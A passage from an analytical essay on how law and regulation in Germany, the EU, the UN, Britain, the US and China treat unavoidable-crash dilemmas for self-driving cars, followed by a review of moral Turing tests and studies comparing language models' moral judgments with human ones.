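- **Rule 7** puts human life above animals and property when the car cannot avoid all harm.
- **Rule 8** covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. These depend on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
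- **Rule 9** forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means treating one person's death as the price of saving others. Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general "may be justifiable", but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Rule 8 relies on the distinction in German law between a wrongful act and a blameworthy person. A court can consider all the circumstances afterwards and excuse a driver, but the commission did not think anyone could turn such a decision into a general instruction for software.

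Rule 9 is harder to interpret, because a program that reduces the number of injuries has to compare numbers of victims. The commission's members could not agree on an explanation. They accepted that a program which lowered every road user's risk equally would be in everyone's interest, including those it later killed, but they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Yet they thought that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger, as in Kohler's case of the motorist who can steer but not stop.

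In the earlier example, the car can brake and hit two pedestrians, swerve into a cyclist or drive into a wall. Rule 9 seems to protect the cyclist, but it may not if "not involved" means outside traffic, like someone on the pavement, because she is using the road too. The commission also said that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, which counts against driving into the wall. That leaves braking, which has the most expected deaths of the three options.

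### What German and European law requires

Germany turned some of these rules into law in July 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act applies to cars that need no human driver within an approved area. It requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. The system is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
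3. If it cannot avoid a risk to one human life or another, it does not weight people by personal characteristics.

Kirchmair points out that parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims. It also did not require cars to save the larger group. A 2022 decree added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", after the company's 2016 statement about saving the people in the car. Under this rule, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important.

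In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission considered dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid harm. It thought that switching a car from its normal way of minimising risk to a special program for dilemmas might be difficult. The group did not say how to resolve individual cases and recommended involving the public in finding a solution.

The European Commission (2022) then set technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Regulation 2022/1426. The car must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and must minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. Like German law, the regulation forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or prioritising occupants over people outside the car. The car's strategy should also account for road users' vulnerability.

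A requirement like that depends on how regulators test it. The European Transport Safety Council complained that the tests in the draft regulation dealt mainly with how the car responds to other vehicles, even though the rules also covered driving in towns, where pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk.

### Three conditions for swerving

A more specific rule appears in an older technical regulation, UN Regulation 157. It covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. As Hölzer explains, the car may swerve to avoid a collision only if the manoeuvre meets three conditions:

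1. It is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
2. It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to slow down unmanageably.

In the three-option case, the second condition rules out steering towards the cyclist, even if there were twenty pedestrians in the road, because it makes no exception for numbers. The wall is neither a vehicle nor a road user, so only the first condition applies to driving into it. That option passes if "safe" refers to everyone's combined risk, which falls from 0.60 expected deaths to 0.50. It fails if the manoeuvre must be as safe for the occupants as braking, because their risk rises from zero to 0.50.

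Hölzer thinks that Regulation 157 and the German Act are both meant to minimise harm. The Act requires cars to reduce harm, so in his view a car may swerve only when it can predict the result well enough. This reading is reasonable while predictions are poor. But if a car could reliably predict that swerving would kill one person and save twenty, the Act might allow the swerve even though Regulation 157 would not.

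| | Personal characteristics | Occupants and others | May the car hit fewer people to save more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 (advice) | Must not count | Must not sacrifice people who are not involved | Members disagreed |
| German Act and decree, 2021–22 | Must not count | Must not put occupants first | No explicit rule |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Must not count | Must not put occupants first | No explicit rule |
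| UN Regulation 157 | No explicit rule | A swerve must be at least as safe as braking | Not by swerving into them |

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule for dilemmas. Before a car may drive itself, the government must be satisfied that it can do so safely and legally, which the Act defines as "an acceptably safe standard" and an "acceptably low risk" of a traffic offence. To guide that decision, ministers must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. A minister could add a principle about how to distribute risk, but the Act does not require one.

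For a short time, American regulators asked manufacturers about ethics. In September 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a policy that invited companies to send it a letter covering 15 topics, including ethical considerations. The agency noted that safety, mobility and obedience to the law can conflict, and that protecting one person may endanger another. It wanted companies to develop their algorithms for such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. Companies did not have to reply, and the policy did not favour any particular answer.

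A year later, NHTSA's *A Vision for Safety* replaced that policy. It cut the list to 12 topics, dropping ethical considerations among others. In July 2026 the agency began consulting on new voluntary guidance. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a document-tracking site, include safety cases, work zones and conflicting state laws, but none is on ethics.

State laws do not settle whom a car should hit, according to Kirchmair. Arizona, for example, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its driving system fails. The rule does not cover the choice of whom to hit when harm is unavoidable.

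### The 2026 UN rules

A UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for fully self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times: *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). It adopted two sets of rules because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that test and approve a vehicle before its maker may sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

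Neither text binds every country yet. Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Countries that accept the Global Technical Regulation still have to decide how much of it to put into their own law. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't put it into US law.

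Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft Global Technical Regulation, under which the car must not cause a collision and, when it cannot avoid one, "shall aim to mitigate its severity". This clause gives no method for comparing a severe collision with one person and a milder collision with two. It also doesn't specify whose injuries matter when reducing one person's risk increases another's.

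The general standard is the competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a car must perform at least as well as a competent human. The proposed official guidance treats this standard as a measure of safety, not as an instruction to choose as such a driver would. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. They could use crash data from a population of drivers, a model of a reference driver or an analysis of good driving behaviour, with no official preference among these methods.

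None of them produces a rule for dilemmas. Competent and careful drivers have no agreed practice for choosing between a cyclist and two pedestrians.

The drafters also had to decide who counts as a road user. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. Other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already required cars to handle animal behaviour, but many of its safety duties depend on the definition of "road user".

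### China's guidelines and its mandatory standard

China has an ethical guideline on dilemmas, which the science ministry released on 23 July 2025, and a separate safety standard. Li (2025) reported in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that the guideline gives priority to human life inside and outside the vehicle. Under the guideline, a system in an unavoidable accident should respect life and actively look for ways to minimise harm. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes Gong Ke, a member of the national committee on the ethics of AI, as saying that developers must fully consider the public's values.

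The guideline resembles the European rules on occupants. Its wording about minimising harm could support saving the larger group, but a manufacturer could also read it as an instruction to brake as hard as possible. The preprint *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls for clearer rules in China on conflicts between passengers and pedestrians. The philosophers Luo and Mei (2026) are more optimistic that extensive discussion can settle disputes about what such ethical standards should contain.

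In August 2026 the Chinese government announced a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires manufacturers to run simulations and test their cars on closed courses and public roads, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode lists the standard's main subjects as driving tasks, the interface between car and user, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance. The UN rules cover similar subjects, and Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China planned to build on those rules with more detailed requirements.

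### The duty to protect life

Kirchmair thinks governments should go further and legislate on how the number of people at risk should count. He starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It requires states to refrain from killing and to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks they know about. They can allow traffic despite its dangers, but they must regulate it, for instance by limiting how much drivers may drink.

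He applies this duty to self-driving cars. If the cars make roads much safer, governments have a duty to allow them. And because software determines in advance who dies in a dilemma, governments must regulate that choice too. Suppose a car can stay on course and kill five people or swerve and kill one. If there is no law, a company decides what the car does. A law that forbids the swerve leaves five people to die whom the car could have saved. If the law requires the swerve, the state shares responsibility for the one death.

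Choosing at random would kill three people on average in this case, compared with one if the car always saved the larger group. Kirchmair concludes that every policy, including random choice, interferes with somebody's right to life and therefore needs a justification. He thinks Article 2 neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group, but that the duty to protect life "might well" favour it, even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

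This is a good argument against leaving the choice to companies, but a less convincing one for counting lives. A government could also meet a duty to take reasonable precautions by requiring cars to brake, or by adopting the conditions in Regulation 157. Either policy would be a public decision, justified on the grounds that predictions are unreliable and that uninvolved people should be safe from swerving cars.

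Kirchmair draws some support from human rights law. *Finogenov v. Russia*, a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces pumped in gas before storming the building and many hostages died. The court accepted the decision to use the gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving, but found that the authorities had planned the rescue badly. Kirchmair takes the case to show that a state may sometimes use a measure that could kill innocent people. He concedes an important difference, since the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered, while swerving into a cyclist would not help the cyclist.

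He also notes that the law already distinguishes by number. It punishes genocide differently from murder, and the laws of war allow an attack that kills civilians if the number killed is in proportion to the military advantage. These examples show that numbers can matter in law, but they are of limited use here. Genocide also differs from murder in its aim, and the rule about civilians compares deaths with a military advantage, not with other lives saved.

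### The hijacked airliner

The strongest legal objection comes from Germany, whose constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. Most German legal scholars take this to forbid ever weighing one life against another. The leading case concerns a hijacked aircraft. Iris Eisenberger has argued that Austrian law also forbids such weighing.

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that someone intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground, if nothing else could stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, which violated their dignity and right to life.

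The government's defenders argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, but the court answered that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. They also argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk that it will be shot down, which the court considered an unrealistic fiction. The court recognised that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but held that the state may use only means the constitution permits. This is a problem for Kirchmair, whose own argument is based on a duty to protect life.

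The judgment could apply to cars if a law ordered them to swerve into one person to save several. The court held that by shooting down an airliner, the state would be using the passengers' deaths to save others, even though shooting down an empty plane would have saved the people on the ground equally well. The cyclist is in the same position as the passengers, because the pedestrians would be just as safe if she were not there. A law about cars therefore can't be defended by arguing that her death is a side effect rather than a means, a distinction that matters a great deal in trolley cases.

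Kirchmair relies on other differences. Shooting down an airliner kills everyone on board, whereas a swerving car only creates a probability of death. He argues that in most crashes the car compares chances of avoiding harm and does not weigh lives. This argument is persuasive when the risks are small. Moving a car slightly away from a cyclist and slightly towards oncoming traffic is very different from shooting down an airliner. The argument is much less persuasive when death is nearly certain, although Kirchmair would allow counting lives there as well.

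The other difference he sees is that all road users belong to one community of risk, while people in a plane and people in a stadium do not. Behind a veil of ignorance, road users could therefore all accept a rule that saves the larger group. The Ethics Commission had suggested something similar, but only for a program that reduced everyone's risk equally.

A rule that saves the larger group may not meet that condition. Suppose every dilemma involves five people on one path and one on the other, and the car is equally likely to be heading for either. If cars always stay on course, each person has a 1/2 chance of being hit. If they always save the five, the average chance falls to 1/6. But a cyclist who usually rides alone might be the single person in nine dilemmas out of ten, and the rule would raise her chance of being hit to 9/10. She could reasonably say the rule is not in her interest.

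In Germany, the judgment therefore seems a serious obstacle to a law that orders a car to steer at someone who is otherwise safe. It is a weaker obstacle to a law that requires cars to keep total risk low, and weaker still where the car will hit somebody whichever way it goes. German judgments do not bind other countries, and the European Convention has no explicit guarantee of dignity. Kirchmair thinks only a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights could clarify the law across Europe.

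### Leaving it to safety cases and the courts

Under the UN rules, by contrast, regulators judge the manufacturer's whole approach to safety. The drafters chose this over strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Auditors check how the company manages safety, and the company must report problems once the cars are on the road.

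This approach can adapt to technology not yet invented, and deals with the causes of crashes. Under one piece of proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during its road tests or the regulator's confirmatory tests. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

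But "unreasonable risk" normally describes the whole system, so a safety case could hide the shift of harm onto cyclists that worried Lin. Regulators could make such a shift visible by requiring separate figures for occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. They would still have to decide how large a difference between these groups to accept.

Courts could deal with the remaining cases through liability, and a judge who knows the facts of a crash can consider details that no legislator foresaw. But compensation for a death often depends on what the victim would have earned, so a company that programmed its cars to minimise payouts would have a reason to protect the rich. A ban on using personal characteristics would prevent this, which is one reason to have at least some legislation even if courts decide most cases.

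### Can the law speak to code?

In a 2025 article whose title calls for regulation that speaks "to code, not to humans", Leon Sütfeld, J. Bronson and Lando Kirchmair made the more basic criticism that German and European rules are too abstract for software that has to choose between trajectories. Such software needs numbers, while people can use judgement to follow a general rule. Hölzer quotes their point that testing the software thoroughly would require "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior".

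The EU clause on occupants shows the difficulty. Under it, the protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of people inside. A programmer might translate this into a condition on the weights in the cost function:

$$J = w_{\text{in}}\sum_{i\,\text{inside}} p_i + w_{\text{out}}\sum_{j\,\text{outside}} p_j, \qquad w_{\text{out}} \ge w_{\text{in}}$$

Here p is each person's probability of dying on a given path, and the weights w set how much people inside and outside the car count. The table applies four planners to the three-option case. Braking gives each of two pedestrians a 0.30 risk of death, swerving gives a cyclist a 0.45 risk, and hitting the wall gives the occupant a 0.50 risk.

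| Planner | What the car does | Puts occupants first? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone equally | Hits the cyclist | No |
| Gives people outside a weight of 1.2 | Hits the wall | No |
| Minimises the highest risk to any one person | Brakes and hits the pedestrians | No |
| Protects the occupant, then minimises other deaths | Hits the cyclist | Yes |

The first three planners all arguably obey the clause, although each endangers different people. The fourth breaks it but does exactly what the first does. An inspector who looked only at this crash could not tell which of those two cars was legal, and would have to read their code or test them in a different case. If the wall carried a risk of only 0.40, for example, the first car would drive into it and the fourth would still hit the cyclist.

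Equal weights do not remove every advantage for occupants either. Suppose a single pedestrian ahead would have a 0.80 chance of dying, but the car's software assigns only a 60% probability that the shape it has detected is a person. It calculates a risk of 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, which is lower than the occupant's 0.50, so the car drives on. Discounting uncertain detections is sensible, but the presence of occupants is usually certain, so the discount mostly affects people outside. The clause does not settle whether this counts as subordinating them.

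The separate requirement to consider vulnerability has the same problem. The choice between the cyclist and the wall depends on how much extra weight vulnerability gets, as it depends on the valences in Ethical Valence Theory, and the regulation contains no figure for programmers to use.

Even the rules of ordinary driving are difficult to translate. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*, studied the rules for changing lanes on motorways, using a formal logic that can express when something must happen. They note that rules in this form may still contain vague terms and lack the necessary numbers. For example, a rule that drivers must signal in good time before changing lanes might become

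$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{change lane} \rightarrow \mathbf{H}_{[0,\tau]}\,\text{signal on}\big)$$

G means "always" and H means "throughout the previous τ seconds". The formula is precise except for τ, because somebody still has to decide how many seconds count as "good time".

Kirchmair's solution is to put numbers in the law. A clause for dilemmas might, for example, require three things:

1. The car must not raise an uninvolved person's risk of death by more than 0.01.
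2. Among the remaining paths, it must choose the one with the fewest expected deaths, counting everyone equally.
3. If two totals differ by less than 0.05, it must brake.

In the three-option case, the first requirement rules out hitting the cyclist. Braking leads to 0.60 expected deaths and driving into the wall leads to 0.50. The difference of 0.10 meets the margin, so the car drives into the wall. If parliament had set the margin at 0.15, the car would brake and hit the pedestrians. Legislators could no longer leave the choice to engineers, and they would have to defend a figure that decides whether the occupant or other people die.

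They would also need rules for measuring the risks. Two manufacturers with different injury models could apply the same clause to the same crash and reach opposite results, and a company could favor its own customers by estimating their injuries pessimistically. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair want regulation that is specific enough to restrain companies' self-interest but leaves engineers room to find good technical solutions. Hölzer complains that they say too little about how to do this. The law could fix the weights and the margin, and leave the injury model to a technical standard, which regulators can update more easily.

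Setting weights by law works best for planners with an explicit formula. Some newer cars use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering, so there may be no weight for a law to fix. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider rules for these systems, and noted that it is hard to see how they make decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. A law could still require such a car to treat occupants and pedestrians equally, but inspectors would have to check by putting the car through many simulated crashes and recording whom it hit.

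## Testing whether a machine's moral choices are as good as a person's

Inspectors who ran a car through thousands of simulated crashes would know whom it hit, but they would still need a standard for judging its choices. One possible standard is that a car's choices are good enough if they are no worse than a person's. Philosophers have discussed how to test whether a machine meets such a standard since 2000, and psychologists have recently tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models often do well, but few of the tests involve driving.

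### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral Turing test, which limits the conversation to morality. They hoped this would avoid the dispute over which moral theory is correct, because the judge only has to compare the machine with a person.

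A machine might talk well about right and wrong and still behave badly. Allen and colleagues therefore considered giving a judge descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, without details that would identify the machine. But a machine could fail this version by behaving better than people. In their comparative version, judges decide which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than the person.

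The comparative test suits self-driving cars better, since nobody needs a car to pass for a human driver. But a car could do well overall and still make a few terrible choices. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of actions and rate the car's action worse in 40, the human's worse in 90, and the rest equal. The car passes easily, even if one of the 40 was a swerve onto a crowded pavement that no human driver would have made. Allen and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must never do worse in any comparison, but most human drivers would fail that rule too.

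A claim that a car is "no worse" also needs a lot of cases to support it. If judges have to choose one action in each pair and have no real preference, they will call the car's action worse about half the time. Suppose a regulator would tolerate a rate of up to 55%. If the measured rate over n independent pairs is exactly 50%, the true rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$0.5 + 1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

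With ten pairs, the upper limit on how often judges would call the car's conduct worse than a person's is 0.76, so a test that small cannot rule out that they would do so three times in four. The limit falls to 0.55 at about 270 pairs.

### Deception, eloquence and a low bar

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study human–robot interaction, argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals. A machine can pass an imitation test by deceiving the judge, or by giving fluent reasons that have little to do with how it acts. This matters for cars because a pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car brakes, however well it can explain its choices.

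They also pointed out that a machine can pass the test while doing worse than it could. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes a second to react travels about 14 metres before braking, while a car that reacts in a tenth of a second travels 1.4 metres. If the car copied the human delay, it would hit people it could have missed, and judges might still find its conduct normal.

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. Designers would make the machine's decision process transparent so that engineers could establish in advance how the machine would behave. For example, anyone who checked the Munich planner's formula could find the negative weight that Geisslinger removed, but a judge reading descriptions of the car's behaviour might never see a case that exposed the error.

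Verification can show that a car follows its specification, but not that the specification is right. If a car is designed to always protect the larger group, for example, somebody still has to judge whether it should.

The moral Turing test also has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*, and philosophers were still debating it in 2025. One argument for it is that we judge other people by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. But people share a lot of common sense, so a few good decisions are better evidence of how a person will act in other situations than of how a machine will.

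### A panel of ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, compared a machine's answers with those of experts. Their early program MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated every possible response on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She then said which response was right, and the program searched for a rule that reproduced all her verdicts. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

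For a later program, GenEth, the Andersons devised what they called an ethical Turing test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, medical treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%.

The test's driving questions were about when a car should take control from its human driver, for instance when the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, and not about whom a car should hit. The result is also less independent than it looks, because one of the five ethicists worked on the project and some of the questions repeated cases from the program's training.

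The 88% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the ethicists agreed with one another. If two ethicists typically agree on 85% of such questions, a program can hardly do better. A panel is also least helpful in unavoidable-harm dilemmas, where ethicists disagree most.

### Judges who preferred the machine

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) believed their study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, was the first to test both of Allen's versions systematically. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. None involved driving. Sixty-eight students in an introductory philosophy course also explained why each act was or was not wrong. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first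 answer.

They showed the pairs to 286 American adults without mentioning computers. For each pair, participants said which answer they agreed with more, which writer seemed more virtuous and so on. The table gives GPT-4's average lead across the ten pairs. A lead of 10 would mean everyone preferred GPT-4 every time, and 0 would mean no overall preference.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
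| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees with the answer | 2.10 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | −0.01 |

GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. Only seven participants had guessed that a machine wrote some of the answers. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed this and asked participants to identify the machine's answer in each pair. 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time, although the researchers had expected them to do no better than chance. GPT-4 thus failed the original moral Turing test, possibly because its answers seemed too good. Allen and colleagues had proposed the comparative version because a machine could fail the original in this way.

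Good writing may explain much of GPT-4's success. GPT-4 led the students by much more on intelligence than on virtue, and it had no lead on compassion. Its answers were also about a quarter longer than theirs. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply published in the same journal as the experiment, *Scientific Reports*, raises this objection about style.

First-year students are also a modest standard. In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion and colleagues used a higher one, comparing GPT-4o, a later model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while ratings for nuance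 did not differ significantly. In a separate study, 501 participants also rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary Americans.

Scientific American reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised caution about such findings because the columnist's questions are so difficult. The judges were not experts, so the study shows how convincing they found the advice but not whether it was right.

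*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the subject of cars. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios, including the trolley at the switch and the man on the footbridge, from 30 people and two OpenAI models from 2022. Another 153 people, paid a small amount for each correct guess, then tried to tell which answers came from a machine. They were right 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. They agreed more often with the human answers when a scenario had no moral content, but more often with the newer model in dilemmas like the footbridge.

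These models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, although many people expect a machine to simply add up lives. In footbridge-type dilemmas, the newer model was less willing. Participants also tended to disagree with answers that used the language of costs and benefits. A model can therefore win their agreement by not mentioning numbers, but a trajectory planner has to compare them.

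### Moral Machine dilemmas for language models

Other researchers use the Moral Machine's dilemmas about a car with failed brakes to compare a model's choices directly with people's, without judges. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models mostly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their choices were more uncompromising.

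One way to measure the gap is to compare the nine effect sizes that the Moral Machine team calculated for people with the same nine for a model:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(\Delta_k^{\text{model}} - \Delta_k^{\text{people}}\right)^2}$$

Suppose a model always spares humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, so these three effects are all 1. If it exactly matches people on the other six effects, its distance from people is 0.82. A model that chose at random would have nine effects of zero and a distance of about 1.07. By this measure, a model that reliably does what most people prefer seems only slightly closer to people than one that chooses at random.

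This exaggeration is a fault in a model meant to represent a divided public, but not necessarily in one that controls a car. A car can only do one thing in a crash, and if it copied the public's divisions exactly, it would hit the young group instead of the old one about a quarter of the time. Few people would want that, even among those who disagree about age.

The gap between models' moral preferences and people's seems to shrink as models grow. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models and found that proprietary models, and open ones with more than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came relatively close to human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the improvement follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in size reduces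 the gap by the same percentage. If the exponent were −0.1, for example, each tenfold increase would close about a fifth of the remaining gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes larger models' preferences as close to the human average, but exaggerated and almost deterministic.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that most did not match human preferences strongly. The models matched them about as well in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. This is reassuring about fairness between languages, but a model could have the same average score in two languages and still answer the same dilemma differently in each.

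### When the labels change the answer

A more basic problem is that a model's answers may not reflect any stable preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with a small version of Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model either gave no valid answer or nearly always chose (B), and almost all its apparent preferences reversed. Swapping the two original labels also changed the results substantially.

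Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the original dilemmas, in which some kinds of victim appeared more often under one label than the other. Suppose the option that spares the young appears second in 60% of dilemmas. A model that always picks the second option will spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, which looks like a preference of 0.20 for youth. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, several supposed preferences disappeared. Small changes in wording still altered the answers of every model they tested, although the models were accurate and consistent in cases without a dilemma.

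Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be steadier, but similar problems appear in other experiments. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction even more than people do. Unlike people, the models also had a bias towards one answer, either "yes" or "no". A model biased towards "no" might give that answer both when asked whether the car should swerve and when asked whether it should stay on course. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice people rate highly is not necessarily sounder.

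A close match on average can also hide errors in individual cases. Ohio State's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) compared two OpenAI models' predictions with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. The predictions rose and fell with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts too high and bad acts too low. A planner that took its weights from such predictions might rank two paths correctly and still misjudge how much risk would justify choosing the worse one.

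### Can a dilemma serve as a benchmark?

All these comparisons treat human answers as the standard. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that this is a mistake. A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers. In a test of recognising cats in photographs, each photograph has a correct label. LaCroix says that a moral dilemma has no correct answer, because philosophers design dilemmas to be hard. Philosophers use dilemmas to find out which features of a case change people's intuitions, and to explain why.

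Researchers who want to score a machine on a dilemma treat the majority's answer in a survey as the correct answer. The score measures how closely the machine agrees with the people surveyed, and calling it a measure of ethics confuses opinion with moral fact. LaCroix worries that a company could advertise a car as ethical because it did well on trolley cases.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but says this is beside the point, because many researchers present their results as more than evidence of what the public accepts. In 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni went further and argued that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. They propose that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because researchers would then have to say which values they mean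 and whose.

The argument against majority labels is sound, but LaCroix overstates it by saying that dilemmas have no right answer by design. Foot and Thomson both started from verdicts they took as known. Some of the Moral Machine's questions are also fairly easy. A car that drove into a child to spare a cat would be wrong under any theory in this debate.

Another reply, from *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, is to compare the model's answers with the full range of human answers, without treating any single answer as correct. This allows for disagreement among people, but it still measures agreement with a survey, and a car has to act on one answer.

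Some tests of a car's moral choices don't require agreement on the right answer. Oh and Demberg could tell that changing a label should not change the choice without knowing whom the car should spare. An inspector could test a car in the same way by running each simulated crash twice and changing only the victim's sex. If the car's choice changed, the inspector would have good evidence that it was breaking the German and European rules on personal characteristics. Tests like this can show that a car is inconsistent or discriminates, but they can't show that its choices are good, because a car that always hit the larger group could pass them all.

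### Philosophers judge everyday driving

Researchers at North Carolina State University avoid dilemmas and study ordinary driving, in order to collect data for training self-driving cars. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?* gives examples such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign. In *Morality on the road* (2025), the team tested a theory that people judge an act by three things: the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself and its consequences. In traffic, the deed is mainly whether the driver obeys the rules. A simple version of the model is

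$$M = \beta_A A + \beta_D D + \beta_C C$$

where M is how acceptable the act seems, A, D and C are the ratings of agent, deed and consequences, and the weights β show how much each one counts.

The team gave short stories about driving to 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy. All three factors affected their judgments, and the effects of some factors depended on others. Utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists did not differ detectably in how they weighted the factors. Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, inferred that philosophers of every school had reached the same conclusions and that the findings could be generalised.

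That goes a little too far, because a study that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. Philosophers of different schools also have less reason to disagree about a rolling stop than about whom to hit. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) has since applied the model to realistic traffic simulations instead of written stories. It notes that the three factors can support different judgments when driving style, rules and risks conflict.

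Two of the factors are also hard to transfer to a car. The car has no character or intentions, so it is unclear what should replace A. People in the study knew how each story ended, whereas a car has to act before it knows the outcome. If the same rolling stop seems worse when it leads to a crash, a system trained on these judgments needs to learn from the expected consequences of an act rather than its actual outcome.

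### Different standards for machines and people

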